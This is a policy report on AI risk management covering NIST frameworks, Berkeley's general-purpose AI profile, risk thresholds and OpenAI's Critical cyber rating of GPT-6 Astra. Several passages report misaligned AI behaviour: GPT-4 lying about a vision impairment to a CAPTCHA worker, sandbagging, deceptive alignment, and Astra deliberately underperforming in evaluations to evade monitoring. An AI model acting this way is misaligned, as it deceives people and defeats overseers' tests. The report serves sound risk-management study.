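Security measures can create privacy risks. For AI in cyber defence, Megas and colleagues recommend logs that show each request and response. If the engineering company logged the assistant's conversations this way, it could trace leaks more easily, but it would also have a record of which employees had asked about cancer treatment or how to report a manager for harassment. The company could limit access to two investigators and delete the logs after 90 days, but it first has to weigh privacy against security. It should use the AI RMF to make that decision because the framework covers both.

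### Whether the documents overlap

The April slides list ten NIST projects and resources on AI and cybersecurity, which helps explain why organisations worry about duplication. NIST says people who helped develop the Cyber AI Profile felt strongly that it should build on existing work. Some commenters feared that the profile's wording could add a second set of expectations to those of regulators.

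The complaint is partly fair, because NIST advises organisations in both the draft profile and the overlay outline to give AI systems their own identities and as little access as possible. A security team that had read the profile would learn little more from the outline about why this matters.

The two documents have different readers, though. Executives can use the profile to plan and discuss budgets, while the people who configure systems need the controls. Participants in the January 2026 workshop asked for guidance at both levels. The overlay also selects among controls, which the profile does not. For PR.AA-05, Megas and colleagues list 12 controls from SP 800-53, copied from NIST's general mapping for the CSF, so a payroll system would get the same 12. In the outline, NIST picks AC-06 from that list, explains how it applies to models and data pipelines, and names one other, AC-03,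 as a candidate.

Duplicate assessments would take more work than duplicate reading. If the company knew which outcomes and controls matched, it could test the assistant's permissions once and file the results under the AI RMF, the CSF and AC-06, instead of running the same test three times. NIST already maps the CSF to SP 800-53, and Megas and colleagues intend to add the AI RMF to the planned spreadsheet for a future version of the profile. Companies would then not have to work out the remaining links themselves.

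For the engineering company, missing guidance is a bigger problem than overlapping guidance. It has more than enough general advice on access, but the overlay for its kind of assistant is still only a title and a short description. Its security team has to tailor the controls itself, and another company with the same assistant could easily choose different ones.

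## The Berkeley profile for general-purpose AI models

The engineering company's assistant, the bank's chatbot and the landlord's chatbot could all run on the same large language model. Each firm knows what its own product is for, but the model's developer knows much less about how the model will be used, because thousands of customers may use it in ways the developer never considered.

The AI RMF is awkward for developers of general-purpose models. Under Map 1.1, an organisation documents a system's intended purposes, its users, the laws that apply and the settings where people will use it. An employer can do that for software that ranks job applicants, but the developer of a general-purpose model would have to list almost everything people do with text. The list would be out of date as soon as a customer found a new use for the model.

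A flaw in the model can also reach every product built on it. Suppose 5,000 companies each use the model to summarise 2,000 documents a day, and an update makes it drop the word "not" from one summary in 1,000. Each company gets about two wrong summaries a day and may never notice a pattern, but together they get 10,000. The developer can look for the flaw once, before release, instead of leaving 5,000 customers to find it separately.

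Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) mainly for the few organisations that develop large, state-of-the-art models. Regulators, outside evaluators and companies that build products on those models can also use parts of it.

### From a gap in the AI RMF to version 1.1

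The project began before NIST had finished the AI RMF. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) observed that NIST discussed catastrophic risks mostly as a challenge for the framework and gave little detailed guidance on them. They assumed that NIST lacked the resources to write more, so they drafted some guidance themselves. They also recommended a profile for general-purpose AI, which they thought would take longer.

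The group then wrote that profile at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, with philanthropic funding from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It held workshops and published two full drafts for comment. More than 70 people had contributed by October 2023, according to the slides *Future Proof?* (Barrett, 2023). Version 1.0 came out later that year.

Version 1.1 followed in January 2025. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* calls it the first annual update. The researchers added actions from NIST's Generative AI Profile and expanded the guidance on several risks. One is sandbagging, in which a model does worse than it could on a test of dangerous abilities. Another is situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell a test from real use.

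No second annual update appears to have come out by early December 2026, so Version 1.1 seems to be the current profile for general-purpose models. Parts of it are out of date. It names GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as examples of leading models and describes AI agents as a technology in its early stages. The centre has published a separate profile for AI agents, which *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) lists among its references.

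### Nine minimum steps

Barrett and colleagues go through the AI RMF's subcategories in order. For most of them, they add their own guidance, pick out the most relevant suggestions from NIST's Playbook and Generative AI Profile, or do both. They then select nine steps, drawn from 11 of the framework's 72 subcategories, as the minimum for anyone who uses the profile.

| Step | Subcategory | What the developer does |
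|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to proceed | Manage 1.1 | Reviews the other eight steps before each major stage or investment |
| Take responsibility | Govern 2.1 | Does the risk work for which it has enough information and ability, or much more than others have |
| Set thresholds | Map 1.5 | Defines the risks that it will not accept |
| Foresee uses and misuses | Map 1.1 | Lists likely uses, misuses and effects on people |
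| Look for severe harm | Map 5.1 | Works out whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe |
| Red-team the model | Measure 1.1 | Has people try to expose dangerous abilities and weaknesses |
| Track every important risk | Measure 1.1 and 3.2 | Keeps a record of serious risks that no one can yet measure |
| Control the risks | Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4 | Scales up gradually, releases in stages and prepares to shut the model down |
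| Disclose | Govern 4.2 | Reports risks to customers, regulators, users and affected communities |

The profile passes the test described earlier because it ranks NIST's outcomes, interprets them for general-purpose AI models and adds to them. However, it adds more to some outcomes than to others. The entry for Manage 2.3, which covers responding to previously unknown risks and is among the 11 priorities, consists of extracts from NIST's documents and references to other parts of the profile.

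For the first step, the profile mainly changes the timing of the developer's decision. Under NIST's Manage 1.1, an organisation determines whether a system achieves its intended purposes and whether to go ahead with it. A hospital can reasonably make its main decision about a sepsis model after a trial, but a developer that waits until a large model is trained has already spent the money and has a model that someone could steal. Barrett and colleagues therefore want the developer to consider new evidence before it begins the next big training run. They also want it to consider uses it didn't intend.

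The table below compares three of NIST's outcomes, in shortened form, with the Berkeley text.

| Subcategory | NIST's outcome | What the Berkeley profile adds |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 2.1 | Roles and lines of communication are clear throughout the organisation | A division of work between the developer and the companies that build on its model |
| Map 5.1 | The organisation documents the likelihood and size of each impact | A list of features that could lead to severe harm, and advice not to rank risks by likelihood alone |
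| Manage 2.4 | Someone can deactivate a system that departs from its intended use | Staged release, a delay before anyone can download the model, and emergency shutdown plans |

### Dividing the work between companies

NIST's Govern 2.1 covers people inside one organisation. The Berkeley profile extends it to the whole chain of companies behind a product. Under the profile, a developer is responsible for a task if it has the information and ability to do something useful about the risk, could develop that ability, or is much better placed to act than anyone else.

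In the example of the missing "not", the developer can compare the updated model with the old one on thousands of documents. It may also be able to trace the fault to its training data, which its customers can't see. The bank knows what happens when a summary reverses the meaning of its overdraft rules, so it tests for that and decides whether staff must check each answer. If the bank finds the fault first, it reports it to the developer, because other customers will have the same problem.

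A customer that trains the model further on its own data takes on some of the developer's duties. This is sensible, because the extra training can give the model new abilities, and the developer may never see the result.

Developers and their customers could still disagree about who should do what under this division. A developer could say that its customers know their own products best, while a small customer could say that it can't test a model it didn't build. Both would be partly right. Barrett and colleagues reduce the problem by assigning some tasks outright. For example, the developer runs the tests that require access to the training data and must give its customers the information they need for their own risk management.

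The Berkeley profile also describes a way to divide responsibility inside the developer, similar to the one banks use. The research team manages the risks of its own work, a separate risk team checks the research team, and internal auditors check both teams. The auditors report to the board, so they can raise a problem even if the head of research wants to release the model.

### Foreseeing misuse and severe harm

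The developer can't list every use of its model, so Barrett and colleagues let it identify broad categories and leave the details to the companies that know each setting. Examples of these categories are writing software and giving medical information. Under Map 1.1, they give the developer a starting list of misuses, including disinformation and help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

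The Berkeley profile turns articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions, such as how a system could be used for surveillance, and refers developers to the State Department's profile for more. It recommends that the team answering these questions include people from security, law, marketing and other departments. For the most serious scenarios, it suggests adding social scientists and historians, who may notice effects on institutions that engineers would miss.

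Map 5.1 is more specific to general-purpose models. A model might discriminate in the same way against a large part of the population, because so many organisations use it. It might fail in several essential services at once. It might also be able to manipulate people, improve its own code or escape human control.

Tests support some of these concerns. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, evaluators had a version of the model try to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, by hiring a worker online. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model answered that it had a vision impairment. The evaluators had given the model the goal of gaining power and told it to use the worker, but had not told it to lie. The episode shows that the model could deceive someone in pursuit of a goal, though the test didn't measure how often it would do so for an ordinary user.

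Barrett and colleagues recommend considering the size of a possible harm as well as its likelihood, especially if the harm is irreversible. They suggest estimating deaths or lost years of healthy life where possible. Even rough estimates would help a developer see that one scenario is a thousand times worse than another. But they provide no way to combine the warning signs into a score, and say only that more signs usually mean more potential for harm.

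### Red-teaming and risks without a metric

NIST's Measure 1.1 covers choosing methods to measure the most significant risks and documenting what the organisation won't or can't measure. Barrett and colleagues make red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, the main method and describe how to do it properly.

The testers should start with an early version of the model, before the developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests, because it may reveal what the model can do. They should then test the final version, since later training can introduce new weaknesses. They should also consider the tools that customers are likely to connect, because a model that can only describe a cyberattack may become more dangerous once it can run commands.

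Some testers should come from outside the company and have enough access and time. The profile quotes Anthropic's advice that experts may need more than 100 hours with a model to understand its abilities in one subject. A quick test that finds nothing could be worse than no test if managers treat it as proof that the model is safe.

If the developer plans to let people download the model, the red team should also check how easily further training removes its safeguards. A model that refuses every dangerous request on the developer's website may comply after someone retrains it.

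Some risks have no good test. Under Measure 3.2 of the AI RMF, organisations consider ways of tracking such risks. Barrett and colleagues go further and tell developers to track them even if they can describe them only in words. One example is deceptive alignment, in which a model seems to share its developer's aims during training but pursues different ones later. When the profile appeared, researchers' tools for looking inside models were not good enough to rule this out.

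The developer might therefore record the unmeasured risk in a register, along with who is responsible for it, the evidence so far and the events that would require a new assessment. These might include a near miss at another company or the discovery of an ability that earlier tests had not found. The register does not itself make the model safer, but it makes it harder for managers to approve a release on the grounds that every measured risk looks acceptable when the worst risk was never measured.

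### Training, release and shutdown

Barrett and colleagues want developers to control risks during training as well as after it. Under Manage 1.3, they suggest increasing the computing power used to train leading models by no more than about three times at each step, and testing after each one. Developers often can't predict what a larger model will be able to do, and a dangerous ability may be easier to deal with while it is still weak.

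A developer that wanted to use 100 times as much computing power as before would need at least five steps, because four threefold increases would reach only 81 times. If it could pause one long training run for tests, the extra cost might be small. If it trained a separate model at each of five steps, increasing computing power by the same factor each time, the four smaller models would together use about 64% as much computing power as the final one. A company competing closely with others would be tempted to skip some steps.

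After training, the developer should release the model gradually. It can first run the model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access. The developer can't switch off copies of the weights once people have downloaded them, so under Manage 2.4 it should publish a leading model's weights only after a period without substantial harm and enough testing to be confident about the risks.

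This is a much stronger interpretation of Manage 2.4 than an employer or hospital would need. NIST assumes that someone can deactivate the system. A model with public weights can be deactivated only before release, so the decision whether to publish has to provide the protection that deactivation otherwise would.

But six months without an incident on the developer's servers would be limited evidence of what users could do with the weights, because they can't freely retrain the model there. The red team's attempts to remove the safeguards may be more informative. The profile also doesn't specify how long the incident-free period should be or how much confidence is enough.

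Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that publishing a model's weights lets more researchers examine it and more companies adapt it. They argue that developers can provide many of these benefits by giving outside researchers access or by publishing the weights of smaller, less capable models. These alternatives are less helpful to a researcher who needs to study the most capable model in detail without the developer's permission.

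For emergencies, the profile suggests a direct line to the data centre's operators, so that they can shut down the hardware at the developer's request.

### Disclosure, scope and other standards

Govern 4.2 calls for teams to document a system's risks and communicate about its impacts. Barrett and colleagues specify who should be told about these risks and impacts, including customers, regulators and affected communities. They recommend system cards, which are reports that developers publish about a model's abilities, tests and limits. A developer may leave out details that would help an attacker, especially if auditors can still see them. It should also record which safeguards it considered and why it chose the ones it did.

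NIST's Generative AI Profile overlaps with the Berkeley profile. It is also meant for organisations that only use generative AI, and it omits speculative risks. The Berkeley profile concentrates on developers and includes possible future dangers, such as loss of control. It also covers models that a company keeps for internal research, because employees could misuse them. The engineering company would get more direct help from NIST's profile, while its vendor should probably use both.

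A companion document maps version 1.1 to other rules and standards, including the international AI risk management standard ISO/IEC 23894, the EU's AI Act, and voluntary commitments that AI companies made to governments.

Parts of the profile's legal guidance are already out of date. The profile predates the EU's completed code of practice for general-purpose models, which gives more detail on the AI Act's duties. It also describes reporting requirements from the Biden executive order that President Trump later revoked. A developer relying on the profile alone could miss what the EU now expects and prepare for US reporting requirements that no longer exist.

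### Tests on four models from 2023

Before publishing version 1.0, the researchers tried the guidance on four already released models: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) explains that they used only public information. They rated how far each developer had followed each step as high, medium or low, or as unclear if they found too little evidence. An appendix to version 1.0 gave their reasons for every rating.

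The researchers concluded that the exercise could help illustrate what the steps mean for real systems. It could not show that following the steps makes a model safer, because they did not compare the ratings with any later harm. It also could not show whether developers would find the guidance practical during training, when they have to make decisions without knowing how the model will turn out.

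The "unclear" rating was a good idea because it kept missing evidence separate from bad practice. But the other ratings still depended on what companies chose to publish. A developer that paid 20 experts to test a model for a total of 4,000 hours might get "unclear" if it published only one sentence about the testing. Another that paid two experts for a total of 20 hours might get "medium" or even "high" if it published a 30-page report.

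Little public information was available at the time. In October 2023, Fortune (2023) reported the results of a Stanford index that scored developers' transparency out of 100. Llama 2 scored highest with 54, followed by GPT-4 with 48, PaLM 2 with 40 and Claude 2 with 36. The scores don't measure safety, but they suggest that anyone rating the four models from outside would have found large gaps in the evidence.

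The test is also somewhat circular. Barrett and colleagues based their guidance partly on what leading companies already did, and they cite OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 as one example of how much effort to put into red-teaming. A good red-teaming rating for GPT-4 would partly reflect the use of its own testing as an example.

The researchers published a second test, on newer models, alongside version 1.1. All four models in the first test are now several generations old, so their ratings are weak evidence of how the same companies behave today.

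Disclosure was still uneven in late 2025. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, used evidence collected up to 8 November 2025. It found that even the best companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight, and that the rest were far behind on basic transparency. Some companies do publish regularly. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, from August 2026, cites Microsoft's 2025 report on responsible AI and a May 2026 post about evaluation work with US and British government bodies. A new test based on public documents could probably draw on more material than in 2023, but its scores would still depend on how well companies report their practices as well as on the practices themselves.

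### Objections and replies

Barrett and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they had relied on public documents and applied the guidance after the fact. A further weakness, about which they were less explicit, is that the people who wrote the guidance also gave the ratings. They might read an ambiguous step the way they meant it, while a developer or auditor might read it differently. Their published reasons let others check individual ratings, but a more convincing test would be to have two outside teams with access to internal records rate the same models separately and see how often they agree.

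The profile is also very broad. It covers bioweapons, job losses, biased training data and carbon emissions, and many of its recommendations apply only "as appropriate". It applies to research projects and organisations of any size, so it would include a university laboratory that trained a general-purpose model, even though a laboratory with five researchers could not staff three separate lines of defence.

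Barrett and colleagues reply that the nine steps are the minimum and the rest is optional. They expect most of the cost to fall on the few developers of the largest models, and little on the companies that build products with those models. This answers much of the complaint about cost, but the nine steps are still imprecise, and the phrase "as appropriate" gives a reluctant developer a lot of freedom.

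In another sense, the profile is too narrow, because it does not provide all the guidance a particular industry needs or cover ordinary security, such as protecting office networks. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge both limits and recommend using the profile with sector guidance and a cybersecurity framework. The bank, for example, would still need the financial sector's framework for its chatbot.

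The Berkeley profile also concedes that best practice for these models was at an early stage and would change substantially. It was nevertheless intended to remain usable for ten years. The general steps may well last that long, since developers will still need to look for misuse and decide whether to proceed, but the details have not lasted. For example, the profile recommends testing models on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems that is far too easy for current models. It tells readers to replace obsolete tests with newer ones, but it becomes less helpful each year as developers have to find more of the replacements themselves.

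The profile's most serious limit is that no one has to follow it. *Under the radar* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, found that evaluations of AI models were voluntary and that companies decided how to do them. The quality varied, and evaluators without existing relationships with a company had limited access. A developer could therefore adopt the Berkeley profile, choose a friendly red team and ignore an unwelcome result. The OECD's public catalogue of AI tools lists the original version as *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI Systems (GPAIS) and Foundation Models*. The entry's space for examples of use is empty, though developers may have used the profile without telling the OECD.

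Barrett and colleagues largely agree with this objection. In a 2023 article, they called for mandatory standards and for regulators with the authority and resources to enforce them. They cited that year's leadership crisis at OpenAI as evidence that voluntary commitments are fragile when they depend on a few executives' support.

Barrett and colleagues see voluntary guidance as a first step towards such rules, and it may have some effect before then. They argued in their earlier paper that insurers or courts might treat use of the AI RMF as a sign of reasonable care. Customers could also press developers to follow the guidance. A large bank could ask for evidence of all nine steps before signing a contract, but the 800-employee engineering company would probably have to accept whatever its vendor had already published.

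## Risk thresholds and the criteria for unacceptable risk

The nine minimum steps in the Berkeley profile include defining the risks that a developer will not accept. Limits on risk can take several forms, which require different kinds of evidence.

| Kind of limit | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | Describes how much risk an organisation is ready to bear | A bank accepts that its chatbot will give one customer in 100 a wrong answer about fees |
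| Risk threshold | Requires a set response at a stated level of risk | A developer withholds any model that it expects to add more than $100 million a year in damage from cyberattacks |
| Capability threshold | Requires a set response once a model can do a stated thing | OpenAI requires stronger safeguards once a model can attack well-protected targets in new ways by itself |
| Prohibition | Rules out a system or use without an estimate of its risk | The EU's AI Act bans building face-recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet |

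A regulator can enforce a prohibition by showing that a system belongs to the banned category. To enforce a risk threshold, someone has to estimate how much harm the system will do, which is usually much harder.

### Whether NIST's two positions are consistent

NIST leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance under Map 1.5, but says that when a system's risk is unacceptable, the organisation should safely halt development and use "until risks can be sufficiently managed". Its examples of unacceptable risk are imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already occurring, and the presence of catastrophic risks.

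These positions are consistent if the organisation sets the threshold for unacceptable risk and NIST only describes what to do when a risk exceeds it. The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advised the president, seems to have understood them that way. NAIAC (2023) quoted the passage on unacceptable risk and concluded that the federal government, like a company, would need to define its own risk tolerance to use the framework.

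NIST places an outer limit on risk tolerance, though without a number, because its examples of unacceptable risk apply whatever an organization's tolerance is. Suppose a hospital documents that it will tolerate one death a month from a faulty dosing tool. This satisfies Map 1.5, but the hospital should still stop using the tool because severe harm is occurring.

The AI RMF's stopping rule is clearest when people are already being harmed and vaguest for catastrophes. Read literally, the rule would prevent anyone from developing a large model, because a catastrophic risk is "present" even if its probability is one in a billion. If "present" means "likely enough to matter", the developer has to decide how likely that is, based on its own risk tolerance. NIST's Generative AI Profile, which Barrett and colleagues quote alongside the AI RMF, refers instead to large-scale risks that "could occur",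 which covers even more.

### What the Berkeley profile adds under Map 1.5

Barrett and colleagues tell developers to base their thresholds on widely shared ideas of what is unacceptable to users, affected communities and society, as well as on their own tolerance. A developer's own tolerance would not be enough to justify a threshold. The thresholds should rule out any substantial probability of a severe or catastrophic outcome that the developer has not adequately mitigated. They can be numbers, descriptions or both.

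In one example from the profile, a developer would not build or release an AI agent that could cause physical or psychological harm, for instance through advanced manipulation, if there was a substantial chance that it would not follow human intentions and no adequate way to prevent or detect this. An agent that was highly skilled at manipulation but always obeyed its user would pass this test, even if the user intended to commit fraud. Barrett and colleagues therefore also want developers to list uses they will not allow, based partly on likely misuse.

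For models that may have unknown abilities, the profile suggests a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the threshold. Engineers similarly post a 20-tonne limit on a bridge that should hold 40 tonnes. The profile does not specify how wide the margin should be or what probability counts as "substantial".

### The 2025 recommendations on intolerable risk

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Researchers at the same Berkeley centre wrote *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to help companies and governments set such thresholds. They drew on two workshops in late 2024 with people from industry, universities, civil society and government, who did not necessarily endorse the results.

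The recommendations cover eight categories of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- model autonomy;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- deception;
- toxicity;
- discrimination;
- socioeconomic disruption.

This list is broad enough that a model could be intolerable because of how it treats job applicants, even if it wouldn't help a terrorist. The researchers propose specific thresholds for only some of the risks in these categories. They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds because a company that waits for complete data may not get it until a disaster has happened.

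One method compares a model's risk with a suitable base case, such as what people could do without the model, to tell a minimal increase from a substantial one. The choice of base case can decide the result. Suppose testers ask novices to break into a practice network, first with only a search engine and then with four successive models, and the developer considers an increase of ten percentage points in the success rate intolerable. The fourth model could reach that threshold when compared with the search engine but not when compared with the third model.

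| Help available | Novices who succeed | Increase over the previous row | Increase over the search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine only | 2% | | |
| Model A | 5% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Model B | 9% | 4 points | 7 points |
| Model C | 14% | 5 points | 12 points |
| Model D | 20% | 6 points | 18 points |

If the developer compares each model with the one before, none crosses the threshold, even though novices end up ten times as likely to succeed. If it compares each model with the search engine, Model C crosses. Withholding that one model may achieve little if a rival already sells something just as capable, but if every company used its rivals as the base case, the risk could keep rising without anyone crossing a threshold.

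The researchers also recommend a margin of safety, because risk estimates may be wrong and safeguards may fall short. With a margin of five points, the developer in the example would act at an increase of five points instead of ten, and would stop at Model B. It would sometimes hold back a model that was acceptable.

### The arithmetic of a risk threshold

A success rate in a test is still not a measure of harm. The simplest way to calculate expected harm is to multiply the probability of each scenario by the harm it would cause, then add the results:

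R = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Here p is a scenario's probability over some period, h is its harm, and n is the number of scenarios. Suppose a developer has a model that is good at hacking and will release it only if R is below $100 million a year. The developer counts only the risk that the model adds to the base case.

| Scenario | Added probability in a year | Damage | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
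| Ransomware attacks on small firms | 50% | $40 million | $20 million |
| Attack on a hospital network | 5% | $600 million | $30 million |
| Attack on a regional power grid | 0.1% | $20 billion | $20 million |
| Total | | | $70 million |

The total is below the limit, so the developer releases the model. But if the probability of the attack on the grid is 1% instead of 0.1%, that row alone comes to $200 million and the total to $250 million. The total exceeds the limit, and the developer doesn't release the model, once the probability passes 0.25%.

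An error of that size is easy to make. The developer might break the attack into five steps and judge that each has a 25% chance of success if the earlier ones succeed, which gives about 0.1% overall. If the true chance at each step is 40%, the total is about 1%. Few experts could reliably tell 25% from 40% for something that has never happened. Waiting for evidence would not help much, because it would take about 1,200 years without an attack to be 95% confident that the annual probability was below 0.25%.

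The result also depends on the form of the threshold. A developer that gave extra weight to disasters might add a second rule, such as accepting no more than a 0.05% chance of an attack costing over $1 billion. The model would then fail even on the original estimates.

### Why developers use capability thresholds

To estimate R, the developer has to know how many people want to attack the grid, how good the grid's defences are and how often the model's safeguards fail. A capability threshold is attractive mainly because it is much easier to test whether the model can break into a well-protected network. The developer can build one and let the model try. It decides in advance which ability would be dangerous and what it will do when a model has it.

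The disadvantage of setting risk thresholds by capability is that capability is only one part of risk. A very capable model behind strong safeguards may do less damage than a weaker one that anyone can download and retrain.

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a model that reaches the "High" level may not go into deployment until OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development. For cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

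- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

Neither condition includes a probability or an amount of damage. Both also leave room for judgement, since OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many" or what makes a strategy new.

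### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical rating

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to which OpenAI applied the Critical level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model was Critical. It tightened security, began monitoring the model's actions during training, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. This approach worked like a margin of safety, because OpenAI did not need proof that the model was Critical before applying the controls.

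By 1 September, OpenAI had proof that its model Astra had built an attack that escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and had combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control of it. OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical but that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Two days later, OpenAI released the model broadly, as its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

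The UK government's AI Security Institute then tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 11 successful runs for GPT-6 Astra, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429, and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168.

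The institute believes these results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) specifies that they bear on the second condition, the one about new end-to-end attacks. However, the test network had automated defences but no security team responding to the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. All the runs attacked the same network, so they are strong evidence about Zero Energy but weaker evidence about other networks.

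The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, which is a sensible way to measure ability but not the risk from the public version. The result would therefore apply differently under each of the four kinds of limit.

| Kind of limit | What it would require for the Astra models |
|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | OpenAI documents how much cyber harm it is ready to bear, and decides whether each model stays within that |
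| Risk threshold | Someone estimates the damage that people would do with the released version, safeguards included, and compares it with a fixed limit |
| Capability threshold | OpenAI keeps strong safeguards in place during development and release, since both models are Critical |
| Prohibition | If a ban covered every model able to carry out such attacks, OpenAI could release neither, even to people who defend networks |

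NIST's stopping rule depends on whether a catastrophic risk is "present" and whether OpenAI has "sufficiently managed" it. NIST's test can't establish whether OpenAI has done the latter.

OpenAI reports that, in its own tests of attempts to get around cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities and classifiers that screen for misuse, so the real success rate could be far lower. Applying a risk threshold would require knowing that rate.

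### The case for thresholds set from outside

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, rated its own model and judged its own safeguards. Some people think that a government should set the limits instead. Their argument depends on five claims:

1. Some of the worst harms from AI fall on people outside the company that builds it.
2. Those people can't easily avoid the risk, because they may never use the model.
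3. The company profits from a release and may lose customers if it waits, so it has a reason to set a lenient limit.
4. When one party profits from a risk that others bear, someone accountable to those others should set the limit.
5. A public body can set a limit that works better than the company's own.

A patient whose hospital loses its records in a cyberattack, for example, never chose the risk. Companies have reasons to be careful, such as lawsuits and their reputations, and OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development. But those reasons are weaker for harms that no one can trace to a particular model. Accountability is a moral principle that most countries already accept for aircraft and medicines. The main dispute is whether a public body could set a workable limit.

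The most obvious difficulty is measurement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that setting and evaluating thresholds for advanced cyber risks can be challenging. One model's results can also vary widely between tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges on one of its test suites and none of the "Elite" ones, although it beat Zero Energy every time. Failing a test does not prove that a model is safe. Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts, and the institute treats its results as a minimum estimate of what the models can do. OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

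These problems are serious, but they affect a company's own thresholds just as much. They are a stronger reason to use wide margins and several different tests than to leave the decision to the developer.

A numerical limit can also create false precision. A legal limit of $100 million would look exact even if a developer's estimate of the harm could be wrong by a factor of ten. A regulator could respond by requiring the estimate to stay within the limit even at the high end of the plausible range. In the earlier example, the developer could release its model only if it showed that the probability of the attack on the grid was below 0.25%. That would put the burden of uncertainty on the company, but it might block many useful models, because no one can show such a low probability for most rare disasters.

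Rigidity is a better argument against writing technical details into law. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to last, but the models solved it the first time they tried. A cyber test written into law in April would probably have been out of date by December. Legislators could instead define the harm they want to prevent and let a technical body update the tests. But some rigidity is useful, because a company can't loosen a legal limit in the week before a launch.

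The last objection is that an external threshold achieves little if developers still assess themselves against it. OpenAI says that an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In Astra's case, OpenAI gave its model the strictest capability rating, and the institute's evidence supported it. But OpenAI's commercially important judgement was that its safeguards were good enough, and the institute's test did not check that because the safeguards were off. If a government could add only one requirement, independent testing of the safeguards would probably do more good than a new definition of Critical.

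### What the EU and California require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lets developers set the level of their own risk thresholds. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer whose model poses systemic risk must define and justify its criteria for accepting that risk. The criteria include quantifiable tiers, at least one of which none of the developer's models has reached yet, and can be based on capabilities, on how models tend to behave or on estimates of risk. Companies may sign the code or show in another way that they comply with the AI Act.

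The developer must also add safety margins to allow for abilities that emerge after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. It may continue developing and deploying the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for example by restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market. These requirements are close to Map 1.5 in the Berkeley profile combined with NIST's stopping rule. The main addition is outside scrutiny, because the developer must give the EU's AI Office its full framework and a report on each model. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

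California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A large developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. If a developer violates its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

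Unlike the AI RMF, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in numbers. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including cyberattacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An attack on the power grid that caused $20 billion in damage could therefore qualify, but the law leaves the developer to decide whether a 0.1% chance of one is too high.

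## Extending profiles to AI agents

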